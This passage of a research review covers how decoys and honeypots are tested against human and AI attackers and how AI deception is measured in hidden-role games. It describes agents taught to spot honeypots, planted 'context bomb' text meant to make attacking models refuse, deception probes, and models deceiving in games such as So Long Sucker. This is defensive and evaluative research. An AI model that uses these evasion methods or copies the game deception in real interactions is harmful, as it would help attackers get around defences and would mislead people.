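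The evidence that decoys slow attackers is less affected by these problems than the evidence about the warning. Players with decoys typed less, targeted fewer real machines, reported fewer successes and stole fewer files. These measures overlap, since a slow player does badly on all of them, but the results are consistent and have a simple explanation. The results for the warning are more mixed and depend on smaller groups.

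Researchers can use a narrower task instead of a huge sample. *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) gave players one specific file-theft task, which made success easy to measure. Deception on the machines themselves prevented players from completing the task and left them more confused and surprised. However, a task with few routes to success may make deception look more effective than it would be on an open network.

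### Honeyquest

A study also needs fewer people if each person judges many decoys. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) makes this possible by replacing the network with a questionnaire. Participants read short pieces of text that an intruder might see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. They mark any line they would try to exploit and any line they think is a trap, or leave the text unmarked. In one example, the bait is a file called "keys.json" added to an ordinary file list.

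The questionnaire covered 25 deception techniques and 19 real weaknesses in 174 texts, 80 of which contained neither. Because it used texts, the researchers didn't have to build working decoys. Of 77 volunteers, 47 answered enough questions to be included. Most were security professionals, and 12 were capture-the-flag players. They gave 3,669 answers, with a median time of 19 seconds each.

Participants tried to exploit the trap in 37% of their answers to texts that contained one, and recognised it as a trap in 15%. They marked something as a trap in 9% of the texts with no trap or weakness, so they were poor at spotting traps. They did better with very obvious bait, such as a file called "passwords.txt", which tempted many people but which they identified as a trap in more than a third of answers. Participants tried to exploit the real weaknesses in 44% of answers, somewhat more often than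 the traps.

Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested whether traps distract people from real weaknesses. Each participant saw the same text twice, once with a real weakness alone and once with a trap added. The test compares how many people marked the weakness only when there was no trap with how many marked it only when there was one. It leaves out people who marked it in both versions or in neither, because their answers don't show whether the trap made a difference. Participants were about 22% less likely to mark the real weakness when a trap was present. If 50 out of 100 people would normally mark a weakness, about 39 would mark it with a trap present.

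This result comes from only five of the 25 techniques, and just two of those had a statistically significant effect on their own. Both were fake lines in a web server's reply, one pointing to a supposed internal service and the other containing what looked like a developer's token. The real weaknesses that people missed were outdated software versions listed in the same reply.

Deception may not have caused the effect, because any interesting extra line might draw attention away from the weakness. Adding a harmless line of the same length and style to a third version would help separate these explanations. In another test, when people marked both a trap and something else to exploit, they ranked the trap first only 36% of the time, so the traps were not simply the most attractive items on the page.

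All Honeyquest participants knew from the instructions that some texts contained traps, so the study can't show what happens when attackers don't expect deception.

The larger problem is that nothing happens after a participant marks something. They can mark a file and never find out that the password inside is useless. A Tularosa player might spend an hour on a decoy, blame the software and try again, but a questionnaire can't capture this behavior. Participants also lose nothing by marking a line, while a real attacker risks detection and has limited time. Honeyquest is therefore best used to quickly discard decoys that nobody finds tempting, so that researchers test only the promising ones on a live network.

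HackIT, the game with 20 real and 20 fake machines, falls between the two because players see the results of their actions, but the commands and machines are simplified. Unlike Honeyquest, an hour of HackIT can show how a player's suspicion changes after they hit a decoy, and it needs much less preparation than a day on 50 working machines. It can't show whether an attacker would notice something the simplified commands leave out.

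### Players who know it is an exercise

The Tularosa players knew that nobody would arrest them or remove them from the network. No human defender watched for alerts, and touching a decoy had no consequences. As Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge, some players may have been less cautious than in a real attack, so the study may overstate how often attackers touch decoys. On the other hand, the study measures only the effort that decoys waste. On a real network, the first touch could also alert a security team, which might be worth more to the defender than the attacker's lost time.

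Short sessions create a similar uncertainty. A 45-minute delay matters in a one-day exercise but much less to an intruder who has months. The red teamers said they usually work in groups of two or three for one or two weeks, while in the study they worked alone and had one day per network. A team with more time might notice that no attack ever works on half the machines and start to ignore them. Cohen's deceived teams didn't learn to do this over repeated sessions, but only one of them lasted to the end.

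Experience is the other major difference between these players and real attackers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recruited red teamers because they thought students lacked the experience and mindset of sophisticated attackers. Red teamers are closer to real attackers, but they break into systems with permission, and the researchers say they don't know whether the results extend to people who attack without it. Cohen's team repeated some exercises with professionals and got results consistent with the students', but had too few runs for a statistical comparison.

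Students may still be adequate stand-ins for professionals on some questions. They might steal fewer files than professionals in every condition but lose the same share of their progress to decoys. To check, a designer would have to run both groups with and without decoys and compare the decoys' effect on each group. Detecting a difference between the two effects takes about four times as many players as detecting a single effect of the same size, which is probably why researchers usually assume an answer instead.

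## Testing AI attackers against decoys

AI agents are easier to test than people in some ways. Each run starts with no memory of the last, so a designer can test the same agent hundreds of times without a debriefing spoiling later sessions. But a hundred runs of one model are more like a hundred attempts by one person than attempts by a hundred people. Running ten models a hundred times each can show precisely how those ten behave, but it provides only ten cases, some closely related, from which to generalise about AI attackers.

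### Honeyquest with language models

In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton gave the Honeyquest questionnaire to 21 language models from ten providers. All three work at Horizon3.ai, which sells security products. The company's whitepaper on the study for executives, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), recommends planting decoys widely.

Each model responded to the same 174 texts as the human participants. The researchers collected three answers per model for each text, 10,962 in total. As the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) explains in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the models had one fixed prompt and a single turn per text, with no tools or memory.

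| Lines marked for exploitation | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Traps, all texts | 78.5% | 37% |
| Traps in file listings | 82% | 42% |
| Traps in web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| Traps in web servers' replies | 84% | 36% |
| Traps in web requests | 70% | 30% |
| Real weaknesses | 77.6% | 44% |

All 21 models took the bait more often than the average person, at rates from 61% to 92%. (The whitepaper also claims that they all did worse than "the best human attackers", but the 37% is an average.)

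People marked real weaknesses slightly more often than traps, while models marked both about equally often. Neither group was good at telling the two apart. If a marked weakness counts as a hit and a marked trap as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.18 for people and −0.03 for models. The main difference is that models marked far more of both. The d′ values are rough because the traps and weaknesses were different items, but they suggest that models marked traps twice as often as people largely because they were more inclined to mark any item. The 80 texts with no trap or weakness could show how strong that inclination was, but *Hacking the Hackers* gives no figure for them.

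The whitepaper claims that models attack traps they have recognised. When a model's written reasoning mentioned a suspected trap, the model still attacked a trap 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it only 20% of the time. But the trap a model attacked was not always the one it had suspected. In one published example, the model Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys and then attacked a third line, which was a trap it had not recognised.

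In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a line was possibly a honeypot "but worth probing". Attacking a suspected trap is reasonable in a questionnaire, where marking a trap has no consequences, and it can be reasonable even when attacking a decoy loses points, as in the earlier worked example.

*Hacking the Hackers* also concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting bait. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and took the bait 68% of the time. Across all 21 models, the correlation between mentioning traps and taking the bait was close to zero. However, a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship, and newer versions of the same model took the bait less often. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for 4.7 and 73% for 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4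 to 72% for GPT-5.5.

Traps did not measurably distract the models from real weaknesses. The change was 9.9% and not statistically significant, compared with a drop of about 22% for people. The whitepaper therefore advises defenders to use decoys to detect AI attackers and not to rely on them to divert attacks. But the test may understate how well decoys divert an agent on a network, because the models could mark as many lines as they liked in one answer and never had to choose between the trap and the weakness. An agent on a network has to decide what to try next, and every step on a decoy takes time.

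### The Tularosa design with AI agents

Tracebit sells decoys for cloud accounts, which it calls canaries. It has a large stake in whether they work on AI attackers, which it describes as "an existential threat" to the company. For *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, Tracebit's researchers ran ten models 951 times in a test account on Amazon's cloud service. As in the Tularosa study, they varied both the decoys and the warning.

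Successful agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) reports that decoys raised an alert before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise. The median warning time was eight minutes. This is better evidence about detection than the questionnaire, because the agents carried out real attacks. But the percentage also depends on how many decoys the account contained and where they were.

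The warning reduced the damage. In *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) writes that warned agents were "significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes", and Brucato writes that a warning can dramatically cut full compromise, but neither gives a figure. hrbrmstr mentions a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7, the model that, in the questionnaire, attacked a line it suspected was a honeypot.

This seems to conflict with *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in which suspicion made little difference. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say that the environment, the prompts, the types of deception or something else could explain it.

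Part of the answer is probably that the two studies tested different things. Every model in the questionnaire was told to look for traps, so without an uninformed group for comparison, the questionnaire can't measure the effect of a warning. It compares answers that mention a trap with answers that don't, and those may differ for other reasons, such as how obvious the trap was.

The studies also measured different outcomes. The questionnaire counted traps taken, while Tracebit's result for the warning describes how far the attack got. A warned agent could touch just as many decoys but do less damage because it spent time checking. Similarly, warned players in the Tularosa study reached their first decoy sooner but reported slightly fewer successes.

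A warned agent on a network may also have a reason to hold back. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a follow-up in the same kind of account, prompted agents to act as red teamers, do as much as they could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. If the earlier prompt was similar, an agent warned about decoys would have had to weigh each move against the risk of discovery, which was absent from the questionnaire.

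Some agents may have given up. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), researchers planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 ordinary runs but in only 2 of 40 with the report. Some treated the report as true and stopped early without touching targets they could have exploited. A warning in the prompt might have a similar effect.

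A designer could test these explanations without much work. They could give the questionnaire to the same models with instructions that don't mention traps. They could also deduct points for marking a trap and see whether models that suspect one become more careful. In the live test, it would help to report how many decoys warned and unwarned agents touched, how long they spent checking, and how often they stopped voluntarily.

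Cox points out that a defender can't give the agent the warning directly, because the attacker writes the agent's prompt. The fake report could be a way around this, because the agent finds the warning in the network. It also makes real machines look fake, which is one of the defender's options in HackIT.

### Separating the decoy from the repair

When a defender replaces a real weakness with a decoy, any improvement could come from removing the weakness rather than adding the decoy. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separates the two effects. The attacker tried to export records from a small mock web service. A page meant for developers accidentally revealed the key the attacker needed.

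Ghifiardi ran an AI agent 20 times in each of three conditions. In the first, the leak was open. In the second, the page no longer existed. In the third, the page offered a fake key, and anyone who used it was blocked for 15 minutes.

| Condition | Records exported | Attacker detected and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Leak open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

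Closing the leak was enough to stop every theft. Without the middle condition, the fake key would seem to have stopped them. The fake key added detection, which is useful to a defender who wants to identify the attacker, but it did not measurably prevent anything.

The design left almost no room for the fake key to prevent thefts, because closing the leak had already reduced them to zero. To test prevention properly, a designer could leave a second, harder weakness open in all three conditions. Blocking an attacker that uses the fake key might then stop it from finding the second weakness.

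Another of Ghifiardi's tests suggests that blocking can stop an attacker who already holds a valid key. The attacker, a script, had such a key from the start but then logged in to a honeypot. The system refused its next attempt to export records about 0.3 seconds after the honeypot login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run to check that the controls worked, so it doesn't show how often blocking would stop such an attacker.

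The position of the decoy also matters. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put decoys beside the open leak and ran a different model once with each of two decoy types. Both times, the agent read the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Two runs can't establish a rate, but a plausible explanation is that an agent that already has what it needs has no reason to explore. The fake key worked better because it was where the agent was going to look.

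These results come from small models that are far weaker than the leading commercial ones. The main experiment used a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the earlier trial used one with 9.7 billion. The agent in the main experiment also knew from its instructions where to look for the key and where to export the records. A stronger agent might have noticed that the key was fake or found another way in. Weak agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In a later trial with a group of agents, all 90 attempts to export records used an address that didn't exist, so the lack of thefts was partly due to the agents' own mistakes.

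### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

People doing their jobs have little reason to touch a decoy, but legitimate AI agents may touch one anyway. In one of Ghifiardi's group trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but read the developers' page, chose the "leaked" key over its own and was blocked. In another, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the fake key and did not use it.

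One case doesn't show how often legitimate agents use decoys, but even a low rate can cause problems. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is an attack, and every attacker and 1% of legitimate agents use the fake key. About 10 of every 11 alerts would then be false. Tracebit says that its customers' own AI agents are already setting off decoys.

Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating use of the bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with something easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block. To measure false alarms, a test should include legitimate agents doing ordinary work on the same network, preferably for many more sessions than the attackers, because every alert is correct when only attackers are present.

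### Agents that know about honeypots

An AI attacker's operator can also tell it how to recognise honeypots. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measures the effect of that knowledge by comparing two versions of the same attacking agent. Both used the same models, tools and networks. They differed only in their prompts, one of which explained how to interpret known signs of honeypots.

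The researchers used three models and eleven network set-ups, and collected 1,544 reports in which the agent judged whether each target was real. The agent correctly identified 19% of the honeypots without the extra knowledge and 97% with it. For imitations of industrial equipment, the share rose from 11% to 97%. The false-alarm rate on the real service was 0.7%, which together with the 97% identification rate gives a d′ of about 4.3, twice that of the probe in the earlier worked example.

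The informed and uninformed agents encountered the same signs about equally often, so the uninformed agents had the evidence but didn't interpret it as deception. Two existing attack programs that also lacked this knowledge, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, did poorly too.

This is a well-controlled comparison, but it tests a narrow form of counter-deception. The prompt included a rule for classifying targets, and the honeypots were well-known open-source products that earlier researchers had studied in detail. The result shows that models can apply a rule they are given, which an ordinary script might also do, but not whether they can recognise an unfamiliar decoy. A designer could test that by leaving some types of honeypot out of the instructions. Adding a version whose prompt says only that decoys may be present would show how much of the gain comes from suspicion and how much from knowing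 what to look for.

The 19% doesn't necessarily contradict *Honeyquest for LLMs*, where several models mentioned traps in most of their reasoning, because the questionnaire asked models to look for traps, and a model can mention traps often without identifying the right one. The headline figure for Rouxii also measures belief, while the questionnaire's 78.5% measures action, and a model might attack a honeypot it has correctly identified.

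Whether an AI agent should attack a possible decoy depends partly on what else it could do with the time. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of how to use a limited number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Each step the agent takes uses some, and the run ends when they are gone. The agent's goal is to break into as many real machines as possible, so it has to decide which hosts to enter and when to give up on one.

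The agent gives each host a score:

score = b × V − (1 − b) × P − μ × (budget already spent on the host)

Here b runs from 0 to 1 and measures how genuine the host looks, V measures how severe its weakness is, and P is the penalty for entering a honeypot, which the researchers set at 0.438. When the agent uses its budget faster than planned, μ rises, and the agent more quickly abandons hosts that have already used a lot of the budget.

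For example, suppose host A has a severe weakness (V = 0.9) but looks only fairly genuine (b = 0.6). Before any spending, it scores 0.54 − 0.175, or about 0.37. Host B has a milder weakness (V = 0.5) but looks very genuine (b = 0.9), and scores about 0.41. The agent attacks B first. If it spends enough on B to lower the score by 0.1 and still hasn't got in, it switches to A. After breaking into a host, the agent checks again and leaves if the host now looks fake.

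This resembles the earlier choice between attacking and leaving, but here an attack on a decoy uses up budget that the agent could have spent on a real machine. The model includes this trade-off, which the questionnaire leaves out. Decoys may also be useful even if the agent recognises every one in the end, because checking them uses up part of its budget.

Xie and colleagues report that their policy lets agents allocate the budget effectively in a pool of 8 honeypots and 12 real machines. The pool probably favoured the attacker, because the real machines were deliberately vulnerable practice machines and the researchers set up the network to guarantee a difference between real machines and honeypots that the later check relied on. The score b is also not a true probability, so an agent that trusts it could still misjudge the odds.

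### From one decoy to three

If a single encounter exposes 78.5% of AI attackers and the encounters are independent, three encounters miss 0.215 × 0.215 × 0.215, or about 1%, and expose 99%. At the human rate of 37%, three encounters miss 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%, and expose 75%. The conclusion that a few decoys will catch practically every AI attacker depends on the encounters being independent.

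Encounters are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same attacker brings the same knowledge to each one. Suppose 15% of attackers have instructions like Rouxii's and take the bait 3% of the time, while the other 85% take it 92% of the time. The average is still about 78.5% per encounter. After three encounters, almost all of the second group but only about 9% of the first have taken the bait at least once, which is 86% of all attackers. In the extreme case, 78.5% of attackers always take the bait and the rest never do, so the second and third decoys catch no additional attackers.

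If a defender plants three copies of the same fake file, an agent that identifies the first as fake will probably recognise the others. An agent with a memory can learn from one decoy to the next, which the models in the questionnaire couldn't do. With three different kinds of decoy in different places, the agent's chances of spotting each one should be closer to independent.

The 78.5% figure may not apply to a live network. A questionnaire shows the model every trap, while an agent on a network has to find each one first. If the agent has a 50% chance of finding each decoy, the chance that a given decoy exposes it falls to about 39%, and three decoys expose 78% of attackers instead of 99%. Ghifiardi's agent with the open leak encountered no decoys. An agent might also mark a fake password as interesting but get what it wants some other way, which would trigger no alert.

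The rate could also be higher on a network, since an agent that makes hundreds of moves has many chances to trigger a decoy. Tracebit's 95.9% is consistent with that, but it covers only runs that ended in a compromise. To decide how many decoys to plant, a defender would do better to run agents on a copy of the actual network with one, three and ten decoys, and count the runs that end without an alert.

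### Defences designed for AI attackers

Ordinary decoys exploit an attacker's false beliefs, but some newer defences also exploit the way language models process text. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) describes defences that use models' biases, limited memory and difficulties with certain strings of text. Some hide real assets or lure the attacking agent into revealing itself, and others trap it in a loop. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a reported 100% success rate for these defences on eleven practice machines, but note that the attackers had no specific means of recognising deception.

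Tracebit's *Context Bombs* tests whether planting a fake secret can make an AI attacker stop. The secret contains a short text on a sensitive topic, chosen to trigger the model's safety rules so that the model or its provider refuses to continue. Across five models and 152 runs, the share of attacks that gained administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 93% to zero.

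The control account contained no decoys, so the difference combines the effect of the text with that of an ordinary fake secret. Ghifiardi's middle condition was designed to solve this problem. The text probably accounts for most of the difference, but a third group with a plain decoy would have separated the two effects.

It is less clear how long this defence will last. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that real attackers will almost certainly use models without safety rules. Thinkst sells competing decoys, but its objection is reasonable, and Tracebit says it has not yet tested models with their safety rules removed.

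*Making attacking agents pay* relies less on refusals. Tracebit's researchers tested nine techniques on seven models, with about ten runs per model for each technique. They left out runs in which the model refused. One technique leads the agent to spend time cracking encryption. The control account had ordinary decoys this time, so the comparison isolates what the new techniques added. With all nine in place, the average number of objectives an agent reached fell from 2.48 to 0.23.

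Four models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, reached no objectives in 40 runs. GPT-6 Astra still reached at least one in 8 of 10 runs, but took an average of 81 minutes per run instead of 9. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive. Each agent had only two hours, so some failed runs might have succeeded with more time.

Given these results, designers should be careful about using the questionnaire to judge how well decoys divert attackers. Models that can mark everything at once don't choose between a decoy and a real weakness, but agents that act step by step can spend most of an hour on a false lead. That delay protects the target only if a defender uses the time. Tracebit notes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts in parallel.

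Another approach is to move the attacker away from the real application. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a web application's source code before any attack, predict where attackers would strike and plan decoys for those places. During the attack, ordinary software monitors each visitor. Once a visitor uses a fake password, opens a fake page or sends an attack to one of the predicted places, the software directs all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that contains a fake secret.

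The researchers tested this on 40 applications with known serious flaws and on 20 new ones they had not used to design the defence. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with decoys and isolated copy |
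|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, original tasks | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| ARTEX, original tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row is the best evidence that the defence works beyond the cases its designers had in mind. For the first row, the planning model's instructions included observations of how Claude Opus 4.8 had attacked the same applications. In the second row, only 31 of the 40 runs with the defence were valid, so the zero is less certain.

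Roh and colleagues also ran the scoring program on the isolated copy to see what happened to attacks that failed to reach the real application. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defence, its attack worked on the copy, so the defence had diverted a successful attack rather than prevented one. If the researchers had scored only the real target, they would have missed this and might have concluded that the decoys confused the attacker.

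The copy also gave the attacker false information. In 30 of 120 tasks run with one of two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine. In five of those 30 reports, it correctly identified something else as a decoy, much as Kimi K2.5 did in the questionnaire. These attackers had more warning than most, because their instructions told them to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts whether or not the defence was in place.

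The design can't show how much of the protection came from the decoys, because the software also moves visitors to an isolated copy when they send recognisable attacks to a predicted place, even if they never touch a decoy. To measure the decoys' effect, a designer could add a condition with the same monitoring and isolated copy but no decoys. Other systems leave the real weakness within reach and rely on the agent preferring the bait. Roh and colleagues cite one of these, AgentTrap, which reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

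Using the isolated copy also depends on recognising the attacker. In the experiments, the attacker sent all its requests through a single connection reserved for it. On the public internet, an attacker could change its address after each suspicious response and start again as a new visitor. Testing against an attacker that does this would show whether the results stay at zero.

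## Testing how AI players lie and detect lies in conversation games

In a conversation game, the agents invent their own lies and have to judge one another's, whereas in a network game the designer or defender prepares the deception in advance, as a fake file or server, and the attacking agent only has to respond to it.

Many of the conversation games used to test AI players are hidden-role games, in which some players hide which side they are on and the others try to identify them. The rules determine who has a reason to lie, and the software assigns the roles and logs every move, so the experimenter can usually tell a lie from a mistake.

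Researchers built some early systems for a single game. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta's CICERO reached human-level play in the board game Diplomacy in 2022, and that a later study showed it deceived other players even though its makers had trained it to be honest. Researchers now mostly give general-purpose models the rules of a game and let them play. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists many such games, including several versions of Among Us.

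### One round of Among Us

In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's (2025) text version of *Among Us*, seven AI agents are aboard a spaceship. Five are crewmates, who have tasks to complete, and two are impostors, who pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates. The crewmates win by finishing every task or voting out both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates or by lasting 50 steps.

On each turn, the model receives the rules, its role, what it has recently seen and a list of possible moves. It writes a summary of what it remembers, a private plan and one action. In a published example, an impostor has travelled through a vent, which only impostors can do. It notes privately that its pretend task in the security room would give it an alibi. It then travels to that room through another vent.

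Suppose it finds a crewmate alone in that room and kills them. The round would then continue like this:

1. Another player finds the body and reports it, which starts a meeting.
2. The surviving players discuss the death for three rounds. The impostor might explain that it went to the security room to fix the wiring. A crewmate who had just seen it elsewhere might ask how it got there so quickly.
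3. Everyone votes, and the player with the most votes leaves the game.

The experimenter can compare the private plan, the public statement and the actual movements. Here, the impostor was in the security room, so part of its alibi is true but still misleading. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore score lying, which requires a false statement, separately from deception, which can use true ones. The distinction matters because outright lies may be less common than other forms of deception. Ahn and colleagues report that *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found that models playing Among Us mostly equivocated.

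### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, and gave each model one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. An Elo rating, a system best known from chess, predicts a player's chance of winning from the difference between its rating and its opponent's. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected result is

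E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the game, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose A has 1,600 points and B has 1,400. A's expected result, E, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. If A wins, A gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, about 24 points move from A to B, because that result was less expected.

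In Among Us, every model starts with a rating of 1,500, and the software compares each impostor's rating with the average rating of the five crewmates. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models, but smaller and non-reasoning models played crewmates about as well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection. In a separate set of 400 games between Llama 3.3 and the smaller Phi-4, Llama 3.3 also did better as an impostor, while Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

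But the ratings measure winning, which depends on more than lying or spotting lies. An impostor can win by choosing its victims well, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone.

Team size may also explain part of the gap. If a team's strength is the average of its players' strengths, a model 100 points stronger than the rest adds 50 points to a pair of impostors but only 20 to a crew of five. The crewmate ratings would then be closer together even if the models differed as much in detecting lies as in telling them. A designer could check this by giving all five crewmate seats to the same model.

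### Detecting lies from inside the model

Crewmates can only judge what other players say and do. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested detectors called linear probes, which calculate a score from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They trained the probes on other data, such as a model's answers to factual questions after it was told to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then applied them to games that Phi-4 played.

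The best-documented probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive output higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

It is unclear what the probe detected to achieve these strong results. Crewmates almost never lied, so a probe that only recognised that the model had been told to play an impostor would also score well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility and found that their probes sometimes reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". The lower score for lying fits this explanation, because impostors sometimes tell the truth and a probe that only detected their role would flag those statements too.

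*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides a better test by separating a player's role from whether its statements are true. Its dataset includes impostors who say nothing false and crewmates who lie. A probe that detects only the role would get both groups wrong. Because crewmates rarely lie unprompted, models replayed 1,616 crewmate turns with an instruction to state a specific falsehood. However, a lie that a model is told to tell may be represented differently inside the model from one it chooses to tell.

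### Rewarding agents for misleading others

Researchers can also measure deception by its effect on other players' beliefs. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents that can't talk and so have to mislead others through their movements and shots. Australia's defence department and Office of National Intelligence funded the work.

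In the main scenario, four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green soldier harvests trees. Blue soldiers have to cooperate without knowing who is on their team. The researchers gave some red agents a bonus of −log(ρ) for each action, where

ρ = (chance that a red player would take this action) / (chance that the observer would expect it, given its beliefs about the agent's role).

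Suppose a blue observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is red, 20% that it is green and 60% that it is blue. If the agent shoots towards the general, which a red player would do 50% of the time and the others 5%, ρ is 0.5/0.14, or about 3.6. The observer's suspicion that the agent is red rises to 71%, and the agent loses about 1.3 points. If the agent instead walks towards a tree, which a green player would do 60% of the time and the others 10%, ρ is 0.5, suspicion falls to 10%, and the agent gains about 0.7 points.

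Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when playing against red agents trained with the bonus, and 0.707 against red agents trained without it. Counting how many players have each role would give 0.659, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deception left the blue team worse off than if it had observed nothing. That conclusion is uncertain, because the margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07.

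The bonus also raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21. Red loses 10 points for a rescue, gains 10 for a kill and gains 5 if time runs out, so that average means it still lost more than 80% of its games. Deceiving the other players about its role therefore gave red only limited help in winning.

Red agents did not learn to deceive without the bonus. Green agents did, probably because red agents had started to imitate them and blue players then became hostile to anyone who looked green.

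### So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker is a four-player game from 1950, co-designed by the mathematician John Nash, in which players must eventually betray their allies to win. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* reports 146 games between four models. Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of the shortest games and 90% of the longest, while GPT-OSS 120B fell from 67% to 10%. *Deception Scales* concludes that the ability to deceive grows with the complexity of the task.

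| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

The headline result compares short games without talking to long games with it. But the ranking also reverses as silent games get longer, so much of the change probably comes from Gemini being better at long games in general. Judging by the percentages, each seven-chip condition seems to have had only ten games, so the difference between 70% and 90% is two wins.

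The short games are better evidence that talking matters. Allowing players to talk in these games nearly quadrupled Gemini's share of wins and halved GPT-OSS's. But honest negotiation could explain these changes as well as deception could.

The transcripts contain clearer examples of deception. Gemini repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and later declared the bank closed. It never did this in four-way games against copies of itself.

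A follow-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), reports 605 completed games in which one person faced three AI players. People won 88.4% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash's win rate fell to 3.7%. The page presents this as AI deception failing against humans. But it also reports that the AI players aimed 86% of their captures at one another, compared with about 67% if they had picked opponents at random, so people could have won without detecting any lies. The win rates also exclude the roughly 90% of sessions that players didn't finish. Few of these players had been eliminated when they quit, but some may have quit because they were falling behind.

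### Permission to lie

The main objection to all these games is that players have to lie to win, so lying is permitted and, like bluffing in poker, isn't considered dishonest. A high score shows that a model can deceive, but not that it is inclined to deceive when it is supposed to be helping someone. The score may also understate the model's ability to deceive if the model recognises the test and holds back.

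Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reply that their prompt states the rules and the objective without telling the model to lie. However, the prompt does tell impostors to craft their speech carefully because everyone will vote on who the impostor is. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that Among Us requires deception and that the models were probably trained on text about the game.

A neutral theme could help with the last problem. A designer could keep the rules but replace the spaceship and the impostors with, say, two departments sharing a budget. If models then lied less, they had probably been imitating a familiar game to some extent. But the game would still permit lying, because lying would still be the way to win.

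Giving players a real choice about whether to deceive would be more informative. Casey and colleagues mention LieCraft (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), a hidden-role game in which agents choose whether to defect. This kind of game can test separately whether a model chooses to deceive, whether it succeeds, and whether it spots deception by others.

### A game in which honesty can also win

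Casey and colleagues' own game, Four Bridges, has no deceptive role. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent who chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses 1 point. An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two who share one earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone knows.

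If all the agents avoid the death room and spread out as well as possible, two get a food room to themselves and the other two share one. If chance decides who shares, an honest informed agent averages 1.5 points. If another agent enters the death room, the informed agent can have a food room to itself and earn 2. Deception is therefore worth about half a point on average, though an honest agent can still get the top score.

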